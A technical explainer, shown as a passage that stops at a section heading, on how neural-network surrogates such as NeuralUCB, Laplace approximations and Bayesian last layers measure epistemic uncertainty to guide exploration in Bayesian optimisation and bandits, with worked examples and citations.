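# How neural-network surrogates represent epistemic uncertainty for exploration, and why noise added to the training target does not

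## What must a surrogate know about its own ignorance in order to explore?

A surrogate is a learned model that predicts the outcome of an option before anyone tries it. Scientists and engineers use surrogates when trials are slow, such as a synthesis that takes a laboratory a day or a climate simulator run that takes hours. Standard methods for fitting such a simulator to data often need 100,000 to 10 million sequential runs (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026, *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*). Researchers therefore run the simulator at a few settings, train a faster statistical model on the results, and use that model instead of the simulator.

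The surrogate can also guide the choice of the next trial. A search that always takes the option with the highest prediction may never correct a prediction that is too low, because it does not go back to that option. Exploring means trying an option partly for the information its outcome will provide. To explore, a search needs to measure how much each prediction could still change with more data. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty and distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter of outcomes that would remain even if the underlying function were known.

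Neural networks make good surrogates for high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, but an ordinary trained network returns one prediction per option and no measure of how much data supports it. Researchers have derived this measure from the network's gradients, from a Bayesian model of its output layer, and from the disagreement among several networks. Another method, which takes less computation, adds random numbers to the outcomes on which the network trains, so that its predictions vary and the search varies with them. Judging whether that variation is related to the network's ignorance requires first establishing what a search needs from its surrogate.

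### The loop of fitting, choosing and observing

The cycle has the same form in several fields. The learner fits a surrogate to all outcomes so far, scores the options with it, tries the best-scoring one, records the outcome and refits.

Bayesian optimisation applies this cycle to finding the maximum of a function that is slow or costly to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the typical problem as having up to about 20 inputs and a budget of a few hundred evaluations, each of which may take hours. Tuning the training settings of a deep neural network is a popular case. The optimiser first evaluates some settings spread over the space. It then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which nearby inputs tend to have similar values, and updates it after every result. If evaluations have no noise, its uncertainty interval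 for the function has zero width at the settings already tried and widens with distance from them. The optimiser picks the next setting using an acquisition function, which is any rule that turns the surrogate's output into a score.

In a bandit problem, the learner collects rewards while it learns. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a website with several banner advertisements, each with an unknown click rate. The site learns only about the advertisement it shows. The problem becomes contextual when the best advertisement depends on the visitor, so the surrogate must predict clicks from both the visitor and the advertisement. A small contextual example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the context (1, t, t²), where t is the time, and a linear model of the reward from each arm, or option, and the learner soon discovers that one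 arm is useless.

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation in which the next action takes place, so the surrogate may have to predict the next state. In the wet-chicken benchmark, a canoeist paddles on a river that ends in a waterfall and must start again upstream after going over it. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 7,500 random moves to predict the canoeist's next position from the current position and the action. The data were sparsest in a corner at the upstream end, but the network's epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner beside the waterfall, where the dynamics are harder to learn. Exploring the least-visited positions would therefore have sent the canoeist to the upstream corner, where the network was less uncertain.

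### Ignorance and noise

Suppose that the outcome y of option x equals f(x) plus noise, the usual assumption in Bayesian optimisation with noisy measurements. The function f gives the expected outcome of each option. A finite data set does not settle f completely. It leaves a probability distribution over functions, the posterior, and the law of total variance then splits the variance of the next outcome into two terms:

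Var(y | x, data) = Var(f(x) | data) + E[s²(x) | data]

Here s²(x) is the variance of the noise at x. The first term is the epistemic variance, which is the spread of the values at x among all the functions that the data still allow. The second term is the aleatoric variance, which is the scatter of outcomes around each function, averaged over those functions.

Suppose two functions are equally plausible, one predicting 0 at x and the other 2, each with noise of variance 3. The epistemic variance is 1 and the total variance is 4. Repeated trials of x will eventually rule out one of the functions, and the total will fall to 3 and stay there. If the function were already known and the noise had variance 4, the total would also be 4, but more trials would not reduce it. The total alone therefore does not determine how much of the variance is epistemic.

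Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split helps in choosing data, applying it to entropy, another measure of spread. In one toy problem, the outcome was 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)|ε, with ε standard normal noise, and the 750 training inputs clustered at the centre and the two edges. The epistemic part was high in the gaps between the clusters. The total did not show where the gaps were, because the noise is strongest at the centre, where data were plentiful.

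They then used each measure to select new training points for 150 rounds and repeated every experiment five times. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty gave a better log-likelihood on test data than selecting by total uncertainty, −1.79 against −1.92 on this problem and 1.18 against 0.57 on wet-chicken (higher is better). On a third problem, where the two measures rose and fell together, the results were nearly equal. The problems are small, and the aim was to learn the whole function, not to find its maximum. Still, both arms of the comparison used the same kind of network, so the choice of measure is the likely cause of the gap.

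### What the choice rules require

Regret is the value a learner loses by not choosing the best option each time. In one round it equals f(x*) − f(x), where x* is the best option and x is the chosen one. Total regret is the sum over rounds. Regret compares expected outcomes, so it excludes the noise in individual observations. A good explorer's regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Greedy choice often fails this test. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two trials, its estimate rises while the estimates for the untried arms stay at 0.5, so the greedy learner keeps playing it. Its estimate then settles near the true 0.7, which is still above 0.5, and the learner never switches. Over 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds, the greedy learner's average regret per round did not shrink to zero.

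The simplest fix is dithering, which varies choices at random without considering what is unknown. A learner might pick an arm at random in one round out of ten. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The learner has tried the first two 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better. Dithering explores the second and third equally often, so it wastes trials on the second.

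**Thompson sampling**, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, draws one function from the posterior and chooses the option that is best under it. In the three-arm example, a function is a set of three success rates, one for each arm. If all rates were equally likely at the start, then after two successes in five trials the probability that the third arm's rate exceeds 0.6 is about 0.18. Thompson sampling therefore tries the third arm in about 18% of rounds, the first in about 82%, and the second practically never.

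Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each arm, not a plausible outcome, and Russo and colleagues warn that the two are commonly confused. If it drew outcomes, the second arm would succeed while the first failed in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of draws, and a million more trials would not lower that figure. The randomness in Thompson sampling must come from epistemic uncertainty alone.

That randomness must also be consistent across options, since a single draw covers them all. In another of their examples, a commuter chooses among 184,756 routes that share stretches of road. Thompson sampling approached the best route quickly, while dithering was far slower. When the weather or a regional jam delayed many roads on the same day, a learner that modelled these common causes did substantially better than one that treated every delay as independent.

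**The upper confidence bound**, or UCB, asks for less. Its score is the predicted value plus a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation at that option:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

An option's score, μ + κσ, can be high because its predicted outcome μ is good or because its epistemic standard deviation σ is large. Trying the option shrinks σ, so the search moves on if the outcomes are poor. This self-correction disappears when the total standard deviation, which includes noise, replaces the epistemic one. Suppose option A has an expected outcome of 1 and no noise, while option B has an expected outcome of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. With κ = 1 and unlimited data, A scores 1 and B scores 2.5, so the search picks B in every round and loses an average of 0.5 each time.

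**Expected improvement** goes back to work by Močkus in the 1970s, and *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still counts it, with UCB, among the popular acquisition functions. It is the average amount by which f(x) would exceed the best value found so far, with shortfalls counted as zero. Write Δ for the predicted value minus that best value, and let Φ and φ be the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. For a normal posterior the score is then

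EI(x) = ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ)

The score is very sensitive to σ when the prediction lies below the current best. With Δ = −1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the score twentyfold, from 0.083 to about 0.004.

Expected improvement is harder to use when observations are noisy, because the learner no longer observes f(x) itself and cannot be certain which past option was best. Frazier lists the substitutes that practitioners use. One replaces the distribution of f(x) with the distribution of the next noisy outcome, which adds aleatoric uncertainty to the score. An option with Δ = −1, noise of variance 1 and no epistemic uncertainty left would then keep an expected improvement of 0.083 however often it was tried, though trying it again could teach the learner nothing. Frazier prefers a version that measures how much one more observation would raise the best posterior mean among the options tried.

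Noise should make an option less attractive to explore, since each trial provides less information about it. For a normal posterior with epistemic variance σ² and noise variance s², one more observation of an option shifts its posterior mean by a random amount with variance σ⁴/(σ² + s²). If σ² is 1, that variance is 0.5 when s² is 1 and only 0.1 when s² is 9. A search that uses the sum σ² + s² to decide what to explore wrongly favors noisier options.

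### The case with an exact answer

For most surrogates the posterior is out of reach except by approximation. Bayesian linear regression with normal noise of known variance is the basic exception, and it serves as the reference point for the approximations. Describe each option by a vector x and let f(x) = x'w, where the weights w are unknown. Before any data, the weights are independent and normal with mean zero and variance s²/a. Stack the options tried so far as the rows of a matrix X and their outcomes in a vector y. With

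A = X'X + aI

the posterior of the weights is normal with mean A⁻¹X'y and covariance s²A⁻¹. Statisticians call a the ridge strength, because the posterior mean coincides with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For a new option x the epistemic variance is s²x'A⁻¹x, and the variance of its next outcome is s²x'A⁻¹x + s².

Suppose there is only one direction, x = 1, observed n times, with s² = a = 1. Then X'X = n and A = n + 1, so the epistemic variance is 1/(n + 1) while the noise variance stays 1. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the prior contributes a precision of 1 and each observation adds 1 more. Russo and colleagues add precisions in the same way to update the commuter's estimates of travel times, but they work with logarithms.

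| Observations n | Epistemic variance | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The epistemic variance falls by 90% between the 9th and 99th observations, while the total variance falls by only 8%. A search using only the total variance could hardly distinguish an option tried 99 times from one tried nine times.

If we add a second direction that the learner has never observed, its epistemic variance stays at 1 however often the learner repeats the first. After many repeats, the draws of w in Thompson sampling vary little along the first direction and widely along the second. The UCB bonus is κ/√(n + 1) for the first direction and κ for the second. Both methods therefore direct exploration to where data are missing, without needing an extra rule.

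The outcomes y affect the posterior mean but not the covariance, so when the noise variance is known, the remaining ignorance depends only on which options the learner has tried and how often. Gaussian process regression with fixed settings has the same property, and with the matching linear kernel it gives the same 1/(n + 1). Neural networks have no ready-made matrix A because the features they use to describe an option change during training.

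### The dispute over the two terms

Many researchers think the division between noise and ignorance is less clean than it looks in the linear example. One objection is that noise is only ignorance at a chosen level of description. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise, so the label depends on the modeller. Measuring one more property of each option can make what was previously noise learnable.

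A half-joking essay on the forum LessWrong, *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, takes this view to its extreme and claims that nothing outside quantum mechanics is truly random. A language model drafted the text and the moderators delisted it, so it carries little authority, but the replies point out that chaotic systems amplify microscopic differences too fast for any physical device to make the predictions the essay describes. Whether true randomness exists makes no difference to a search with a fixed set of measurements, because the search cannot learn to predict scatter whose causes it does not record.

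*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024; published at ICML 2025) finds that researchers use each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the evaluation data, or the model's own estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data. The paper proposes starting from a decision and its loss, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance when the loss is squared error and the entropy when it is logarithmic. How much of this uncertainty is reducible depends on the learning method and the policy for gathering data.

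They also examined BALD, the expected information gain about a model's parameters, which is the most common information-theoretic measure of epistemic uncertainty. In simple models with exact inference, BALD could be far from the long-run fall in predictive entropy that it is supposed to measure. It was closer to the information that the next observation alone provides about the parameters. This may explain why BALD was better than total entropy for selecting data in their experiments, even where total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall.

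*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible by more data". In one example, all training data come from one location, where labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label at a second location. Data from the first location carry no information about the bit, but a single observation at the second reveals it. The usual measure classes this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, even though more data of the same kind never reduce it. The paper proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. This result matters less to a search than to a passive learner, because a search can visit the second location, and resolving this kind of uncertainty is the purpose of exploration.

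Researchers disagree even about whether epistemic uncertainty is high or low in a given case. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives the example of a coin for which the data have left two hypotheses, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree put it at its maximum here, while those who go by the number of remaining hypotheses put it near zero. The review also reports a benchmark in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, found a similar coupling in an ensemble of five image classifiers, and argue for a third category for doubt about whether an input belongs to the domain. These findings are evidence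 against particular estimators, mostly in classification, and do not affect the identity for the variance.

Regret depends on f, so the definition of uncertainty used for exploration should too. From here on, epistemic uncertainty means the spread of f(x) across the functions that remain plausible given the data, for a fixed description of the options and a fixed class of functions. More data reduce it if the search can choose where to collect them. Aleatoric uncertainty means the spread of outcomes around f(x). The two-hypothesis coin therefore has high epistemic uncertainty, as it should, because one toss would show which of two very different values is correct.

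Under this definition, the epistemic variance can shrink toward zero around a wrong answer if the class of functions is wrong. When the model is a straight line, for example, the variance falls as 1/(n + 1) whether the true function is a line or a curve.

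## How can a network's gradients measure what it does not know?

The exact posterior for a linear model needs a fixed vector x for each option. In a neural network, the gradient of the output can replace that vector. The gradient g(x) lists the derivatives of the prediction f(x; θ) with respect to all the weights θ, so the entry for a weight is large when a small change in that weight would move the prediction a lot. A prediction is poorly supported if it depends on combinations of weights that past observations have not constrained.

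### Why a wide network is almost linear

Near its initial weights θ₀, a network is close to its first-order Taylor expansion:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)'(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. Fitting it is therefore linear regression, with g(x) in place of x and the weight change θ − θ₀ in place of w.

The gradients also determine how learning about one option affects the prediction for another. A small gradient-descent step on the squared error at x₁ changes the prediction at x₂ in proportion to the error times g(x₁)'g(x₂). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this inner product the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. When the gradients at two options point in similar directions, an outcome at one is informative about the other, so the NTK acts as a measure of similarity between options.

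The expansion is accurate only while the weights stay near θ₀, and a large width keeps them there. Each prediction of a wide network adds up the contributions of many units, so training can fit the data by moving each weight very little. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) proves that after t rounds the weights of a sufficiently wide network lie within 2√(t/(am)) of their starting point, where m is the number of units in each hidden layer and a is the ridge strength. Quadrupling the width therefore halves this bound. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that the linear model describes training exactly at infinite width and reports close agreement in networks of practical size.

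The linear posterior then carries over. After observations at x₁, …, xₙ,

A = g(x₁)g(x₁)' + … + g(xₙ)g(xₙ)' + aI

and the epistemic variance at x is s²g(x)'A⁻¹g(x), where s² is the noise variance.

### NeuralUCB step by step

Zhou, Li and Gu built a contextual bandit algorithm, NeuralUCB, on this formula. The learner starts with A = aI and with random weights in two mirrored halves that cancel, so every prediction is zero. The gradients are not zero, so the uncertainty is positive from the start. Each round then has five steps:

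1. Compute the prediction f(x) and the gradient g(x) of every available option at the current weights.
2. Give each option the score f(x) + κ√(g(x)'A⁻¹g(x)/m).
3. Try the option with the highest score and record its outcome.
4. Add g(x)g(x)'/m for that option to A.
5. Retrain the network from θ₀ on all outcomes so far, with a penalty on the distance from θ₀.

Dividing by m offsets a factor of √m in the network's output, and the penalty corresponds to the ridge term in the linear model. Let q be the value of g(x)'A⁻¹g(x)/m for an option before any trial. If the option's gradient stays the same, n trials of that option reduce the value to q/(1 + nq). The bonus also falls for untried options with similar gradients, which is how the search generalises.

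NeuralUCB differs from exact linear regression because its gradients change whenever the network retrains, and it does not recompute the terms already in A. The sum therefore mixes gradients from different sets of weights, which does little harm if the weights barely change.

The theory also gives a long formula for κ, but in their experiments Zhou and colleagues used a constant and chose the best value between 0.01 and 10. The matrix therefore determined how uncertain the options were relative to one another, but the weight given to that uncertainty came from tuning.

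### The same quantity in Thompson sampling and in the Laplace approximation

In *Neural Thompson Sampling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) draw a number for each option from a normal distribution with mean f(x) and variance proportional to g(x)'A⁻¹g(x), then try the option with the highest draw. The variance has no added term for the scatter of outcomes, so each draw, which they call an estimated reward, is a plausible expected outcome, as Thompson sampling requires. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) presents the method as linear Thompson sampling with gradient features.

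The linear version draws one set of weights for all options, but Zhang and colleagues draw a value separately for each option because networks have too many weights to sample efficiently. If two options have the same gradient, their sampled values should rise above or fall below their predictions together, but separate draws can raise one and lower the other. The highest of 100 independent draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a group of 100 near-duplicates could attract far more exploration than a single option with the same uncertainty.

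When outcomes arrived late and in batches, Neural Thompson Sampling had lower regret than NeuralUCB, probably because its random draws kept its choices varying between updates.

The **Laplace approximation**, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature of the loss there. The data largely determine combinations of weights along which the loss rises steeply, while those along which it is flat remain uncertain.

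MacKay used the full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), the method fell out of favour when networks grew too large for this, and cheaper approximations later revived it. Most of them start from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which, as *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) explains, drops the part of the Hessian that is infeasible to compute. For normal noise and a ridge penalty, the remaining curvature is

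(1/s²)[g(x₁)g(x₁)' + … + g(xₙ)g(xₙ)' + aI] = A/s²

Its inverse is s²A⁻¹, the covariance of the linear posterior. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) proves more generally that this approximation equals exact Bayesian linear regression on the linearised network.

The **linearised Laplace approximation** also uses the linear expansion to make predictions. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) traces this step to a 2019 proposal to fix the original method's severe underfitting. All the gradients come from the same trained weights, and users can apply the method to a network trained in the ordinary way.

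Unlike in the linear model, the outcomes affect the variance, because they shape the trained weights and therefore the gradients. With yes-or-no outcomes, each term in the sum is also multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so an observation with p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, f(x) = v max(0, wx), and training has left both weights at 1. For positive x, the derivatives with respect to v and w are both x, so g(x) = (x, x). For negative x, the unit is inactive and g(x) = (0, 0).

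Let the ridge strength and the noise variance be 1. Before any data A is the identity matrix, and the variance at x is g(x)'g(x), or 2x² for positive x. One observation at x = 1 adds a matrix of ones, which gives

A = [2 1; 1 2] and A⁻¹ = ⅓[2 −1; −1 2]

A common shortcut, the diagonal approximation, keeps only the diagonal of A. Here that leaves 2 for each weight.

| Input x | Variance before data | After one observation at x = 1, full matrix | After the same observation, diagonal only |
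|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8/3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observation at x = 1 reduces the variance at x = 2 by the same proportion as at x = 1, because the two gradients are parallel. The remaining variance is four times as large at x = 2 as at x = 1, because an error in the slope changes the prediction twice as much there.

The zero at x = −1 is false confidence, because nobody has tried that input. It is zero only because neither weight affects the prediction there while the unit is inactive. If the prediction of 0 is lower than the other scores, a UCB search will never try x = −1.

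Linearisation causes this. In the approximate posterior, w has mean 1 and variance 2/3, so it is negative in about 11% of draws. In those draws the original network would usually give a nonzero output at −1, but the linear expansion leaves out that possibility.

Adding a second hidden unit with w = −1 and v = 1 would correct the estimate. The variance at −1 would be 2, and the observation at x = 1 would not change it, because the two inputs activate different units. A random ReLU unit without a bias has a one-half probability of being inactive at a given input, so the probability that 20 independent units are all inactive there is about one in a million. A wider network is therefore less likely to fail in this way, and its linear approximation is also more accurate.

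The standard deviation still grows with distance from the data. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) point out that a ReLU network's prediction and its standard deviation both change linearly far from the data. In the example with κ = 1, the UCB score after the observation is x + 0.82x for positive x, so the search always proposes the largest input allowed. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel does not have this tendency, because its mean and variance return to constant values far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend limiting the inputs and starting from random points spread across the range, though they consider this only a partial fix.

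### What the regret bound guarantees

For T rounds with K options each, Zhou and colleagues prove that with high probability NeuralUCB's total regret is at most of order d̃√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues prove the same order for Neural Thompson Sampling. The quantity d̃ is the effective dimension,

d̃ = log det(I + H/a) / log(1 + TK/a)

where H contains the infinite-width NTK between every pair of the TK options that appear during the run. If only a few eigenvalues of H are appreciable, d̃ is roughly their number or less. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, which would have made it useless for a very wide network. If d̃ grows more slowly than √T, regret per round shrinks towards zero.

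Their proof assumes nothing about the reward function except that its values lie between 0 and 1. If the network is wide enough, some change in the weights makes the linear model match the expected reward exactly at all TK options. However, the regret bound depends on the size of that change, which can be large. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves that for some rewards the bound grows at least in proportion to T. It then guarantees nothing, since total regret cannot exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

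The effective dimension can also be too large. It is closely related to the information gain, which measures how much T observations can reveal about the function. For the NTK of a ReLU network with d inputs, the best upper bound on the information gain cited in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) grows as T^((d−1)/d). Multiplying this by √T gives a regret bound that grows faster than T for any d above 2.

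Kassraie and Krause solved this problem with a variant called SupNeuralUCB, whose regret bound is the square root of the product of T and the information gain. In the worst case, this bound is barely sublinear, growing as T^(1−1/(2d)). With 20 inputs, the bound on regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/40), so halving it would take about a trillion times as many rounds. Real problems may be much easier, and Zhou and colleagues note that the effective dimension grows only logarithmically in several special cases.

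The width conditions are further from practice. With a = 1, one of the conditions for NeuralUCB requires the width m to be at least proportional to T⁷, or 10²⁸ for 10,000 rounds, before counting the constant and the dependence on depth. The networks in the NeuralUCB experiments had 20 or 100 hidden units. Zhou and colleagues think the condition is probably much stricter than necessary, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the current state of NTK theory. The success of small networks in these tests is evidence for the algorithm, but the theorem does not explain why networks that small succeed.

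### The cost of the full matrix

A network with p weights has a p × p matrix A. In NeuralUCB's synthetic tests p was 420, so the matrix was easy to handle. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the same design with 100 hidden units has about 784,000 weights, and the full matrix would take up roughly 2.5 terabytes in single precision. Inverting it from scratch takes on the order of p³ operations.

When there are few observations, an equivalent formula avoids the problem by inverting an n × n matrix of NTK values between the observed options. This takes little compute for the few hundred evaluations typical of Bayesian optimisation, but a lot in long bandit runs, where both n and p are large.

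Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore used the diagonal approximation on real data, which stores only p numbers. Their regret theorems cover the full matrix, and neither paper proves a guarantee for the diagonal version it tested.

In the two-weight example, the observation at x = 1 constrains the sum of the two weight changes but not their difference. Suppose a larger network had another option whose gradient was (1, −1) for these two weights and zero elsewhere. The full matrix would correctly leave that option's variance at 2 while reducing the variance at x = 1 to 2/3. The diagonal approximation gives both a variance of 1, so a search using it could not tell which direction it had already explored.

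The error in scale can also be large. If p weights all have a derivative of 1 at an option, one observation of that option reduces its variance from p to p/(p + 1) with the full matrix but only to p/2 with the diagonal. Tuning κ can correct an error in scale that all options share, but it cannot restore the distinction between directions that the diagonal loses.

Still, a diagonal version can explore well. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) applied one to Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that predicts the long-run return of each action. The agent keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Before each episode, it draws a complete set of weights, with more variation where the average is small, and acts on them until the episode ends, so all its predictions vary together.

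Schmitt and colleagues used only the diagonal of the matrix because the memory for the full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. The agent also adds noise to the target when it computes the squared gradients, because otherwise a weight would appear unconstrained whenever the prediction error was zero. On Deep Sea, a hard exploration benchmark, the method matched Bootstrapped DQN, which uses an ensemble.

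Keeping the full matrix for only a small subset of the weights has the opposite bias in the example, where it understates the variance. With only v, the variance at x = 1 after the observation would be 1/2 instead of 2/3. Raha and colleagues prove that every such sub-network understates the average variance of the full approximation, and that adding weights to the subset never widens the gap. They recommend keeping the weights with the largest average squared gradients. In a bandit test with a network of 11,001 weights, keeping 100 or 500 weights chosen by this rule or a refinement of it led to less regret than using the older selection rules.

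Other approximations keep more of the structure of A. A Kronecker factorisation represents each layer's block of A as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this reduces 100 million entries to 20,000. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) concludes that such methods generally trade fidelity for reduced computation. *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (2022) avoids building the matrix by training a randomised model for each function it draws. At infinite width, each trained model is a sample from the Gaussian process posterior with the NTK as its kernel.

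### Networks that learn features

In the infinite-width limit, the gradient features stay fixed during training, so the theory leaves out the adaptation to data that largely makes networks good surrogates. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of fixing the features with NeuralUCB₀, a variant that freezes the gradient features at the initial weights and runs linear regression on them. NeuralUCB₀ has a regret bound comparable to that of ordinary NeuralUCB but performed worse in their experiments.

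The linearised Laplace approximation expands around the trained weights, so it can use learned features and does not depend on infinite width. However, the expansion is accurate only close to those weights, and it ignores very different weights that can also fit the data. Raha and colleagues say that, outside the wide-network limits, no general theory guarantees that the approximation matches the true posterior, and they advise reading it as a local description of uncertainty.

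The gradients retain some information that the learned features have lost. Suppose the network is f(x) = v max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with v = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so its prediction currently does not depend on x₂. The derivative with respect to w₂ is still x₂ wherever the unit is active. After one observation at (1, 0), the variance is 2/3 at (1, 0) but 5/3 at (1, 1). An unfamiliar value of x₂ therefore gets a larger bonus even though it does not affect the prediction.

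The most direct recent test of gradients from trained networks is *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026). It trains a network to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, from which the forces follow, and estimates uncertainty from the gradient of the predicted energy with respect to all the weights. On held-out arrangements, the uncertainty from a single network had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual force error, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.35 for dropout, which switches off random units.

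They also use the fact that A does not contain the outcomes. As soon as the search selects an arrangement x₁, it can update the uncertainty U of every other arrangement x, before anyone has computed the true energy:

new U(x) = U(x) − C(x, x₁)²/(a + U(x₁))

Here C(x, x₁) is the posterior covariance of the predictions at x and x₁. In the two-weight example, selecting x = 1 reduces the uncertainty at x = 2 from 8 to 8 − 4²/(1 + 2) = 8/3, as in the table. The update keeps the search from filling a batch with near-copies of the same arrangement.

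With 1,000 labelled arrangements from a data set of chemical reactions, the method reached a force error of about 1.2 kcal/mol/Å, compared with about 4 for selection by the ensemble. Without the updates within each batch, its error was about 3, so most of the advantage over the ensemble came from avoiding redundant choices.

Ananth and Yue compress each gradient with a random projection to keep the matrix small. Varying the projection's size between 128 and 2,048 dimensions made no consistent difference to the final error. The complete cycle took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble. Their goal was an accurate model of all the arrangements, so they did not test whether the bonus is an efficient way to find a maximum.

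Results with very few observations are less favourable. *MASPOB* (2026) optimises prompts for multi-agent language-model systems with only 50 evaluations. It normally uses a linear bonus on a representation learned by its network, and it performed worse when a neural estimate of uncertainty replaced that bonus. Over 45 rounds, the linear uncertainty fell by 72% and the neural one by 22%. The neural estimate may still have been accurate, since 45 observations can constrain at most 45 directions among the gradients, but the result suggests that such a general description of the options can hurt performance when the budget is small.

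*CB-Orchestrator* (2026), which selects workflows for language-model agents, goes further by computing its bonus from the original input features and using the network only for prediction. It outperformed NeuralUCB on its task, but such comparisons need care because the name NeuralUCB covers different methods. *CB-Orchestrator* describes NeuralUCB's matrix as the size of the last layer, whereas the matrix in the original method covers all the weights. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) states that its NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling use the features of the penultimate layer instead of full gradients.

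The same shortcut makes Laplace surrogates practical for screening molecules. Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space*, search libraries of millions of compounds for those that a physical simulation predicts will bind well to a protein. They train an ordinary network to predict the simulation's score, then add a Laplace approximation and simulate the 5,000 molecules with the highest UCB scores in the selected part of the library. They repeat this for 20 rounds. Laplace gave the strongest or most consistent results when they compared it with dropout and with an estimate based on the path of the weights during training.

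Haddadnia and colleagues describe the method as a posterior over the network's weights, but their implementation covers only the final layer. That layer receives 128 features, so its matrix has about 130 rows. The layer before it alone has more than 65,000 weights.

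## What does a Bayesian output layer capture, and what does it miss?

Most networks end with a weighted sum. The activations that enter the final layer, called the last-layer features, form a vector h(x), and the prediction is h(x)'w, where w now contains only the output weights. If the earlier layers stay fixed, h(x) is a fixed set of features for the option, as in a linear model, so the exact linear posterior applies to w. Researchers call this surrogate a Bayesian last layer or a neural-linear model.

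The derivative of the prediction with respect to an output weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, so the feature vector h(x) is the output-layer block of the gradient g(x). A Bayesian last layer keeps only this block and treats every other weight as known.

### Linear regression on learned features

The learner first trains the whole network in the ordinary way. It then computes h for every option tried so far, stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix Z, and sets A = Z'Z + aI. For a new option x, this gives

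- the predicted value h(x)'A⁻¹Z'y,
- the epistemic variance s²h(x)'A⁻¹h(x),
- and the noise variance s².

The noise is a separate term, so a search can leave it out when deciding what to explore.

The matrix A has one row per feature instead of one per weight. The MNIST network has 100 last-layer features, so its last-layer matrix has 10,000 entries and takes up 40 kilobytes, while its full-gradient matrix would take up 2.5 terabytes. Adding an observation takes on the order of 10,000 operations.

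### From DNGO to variational last layers

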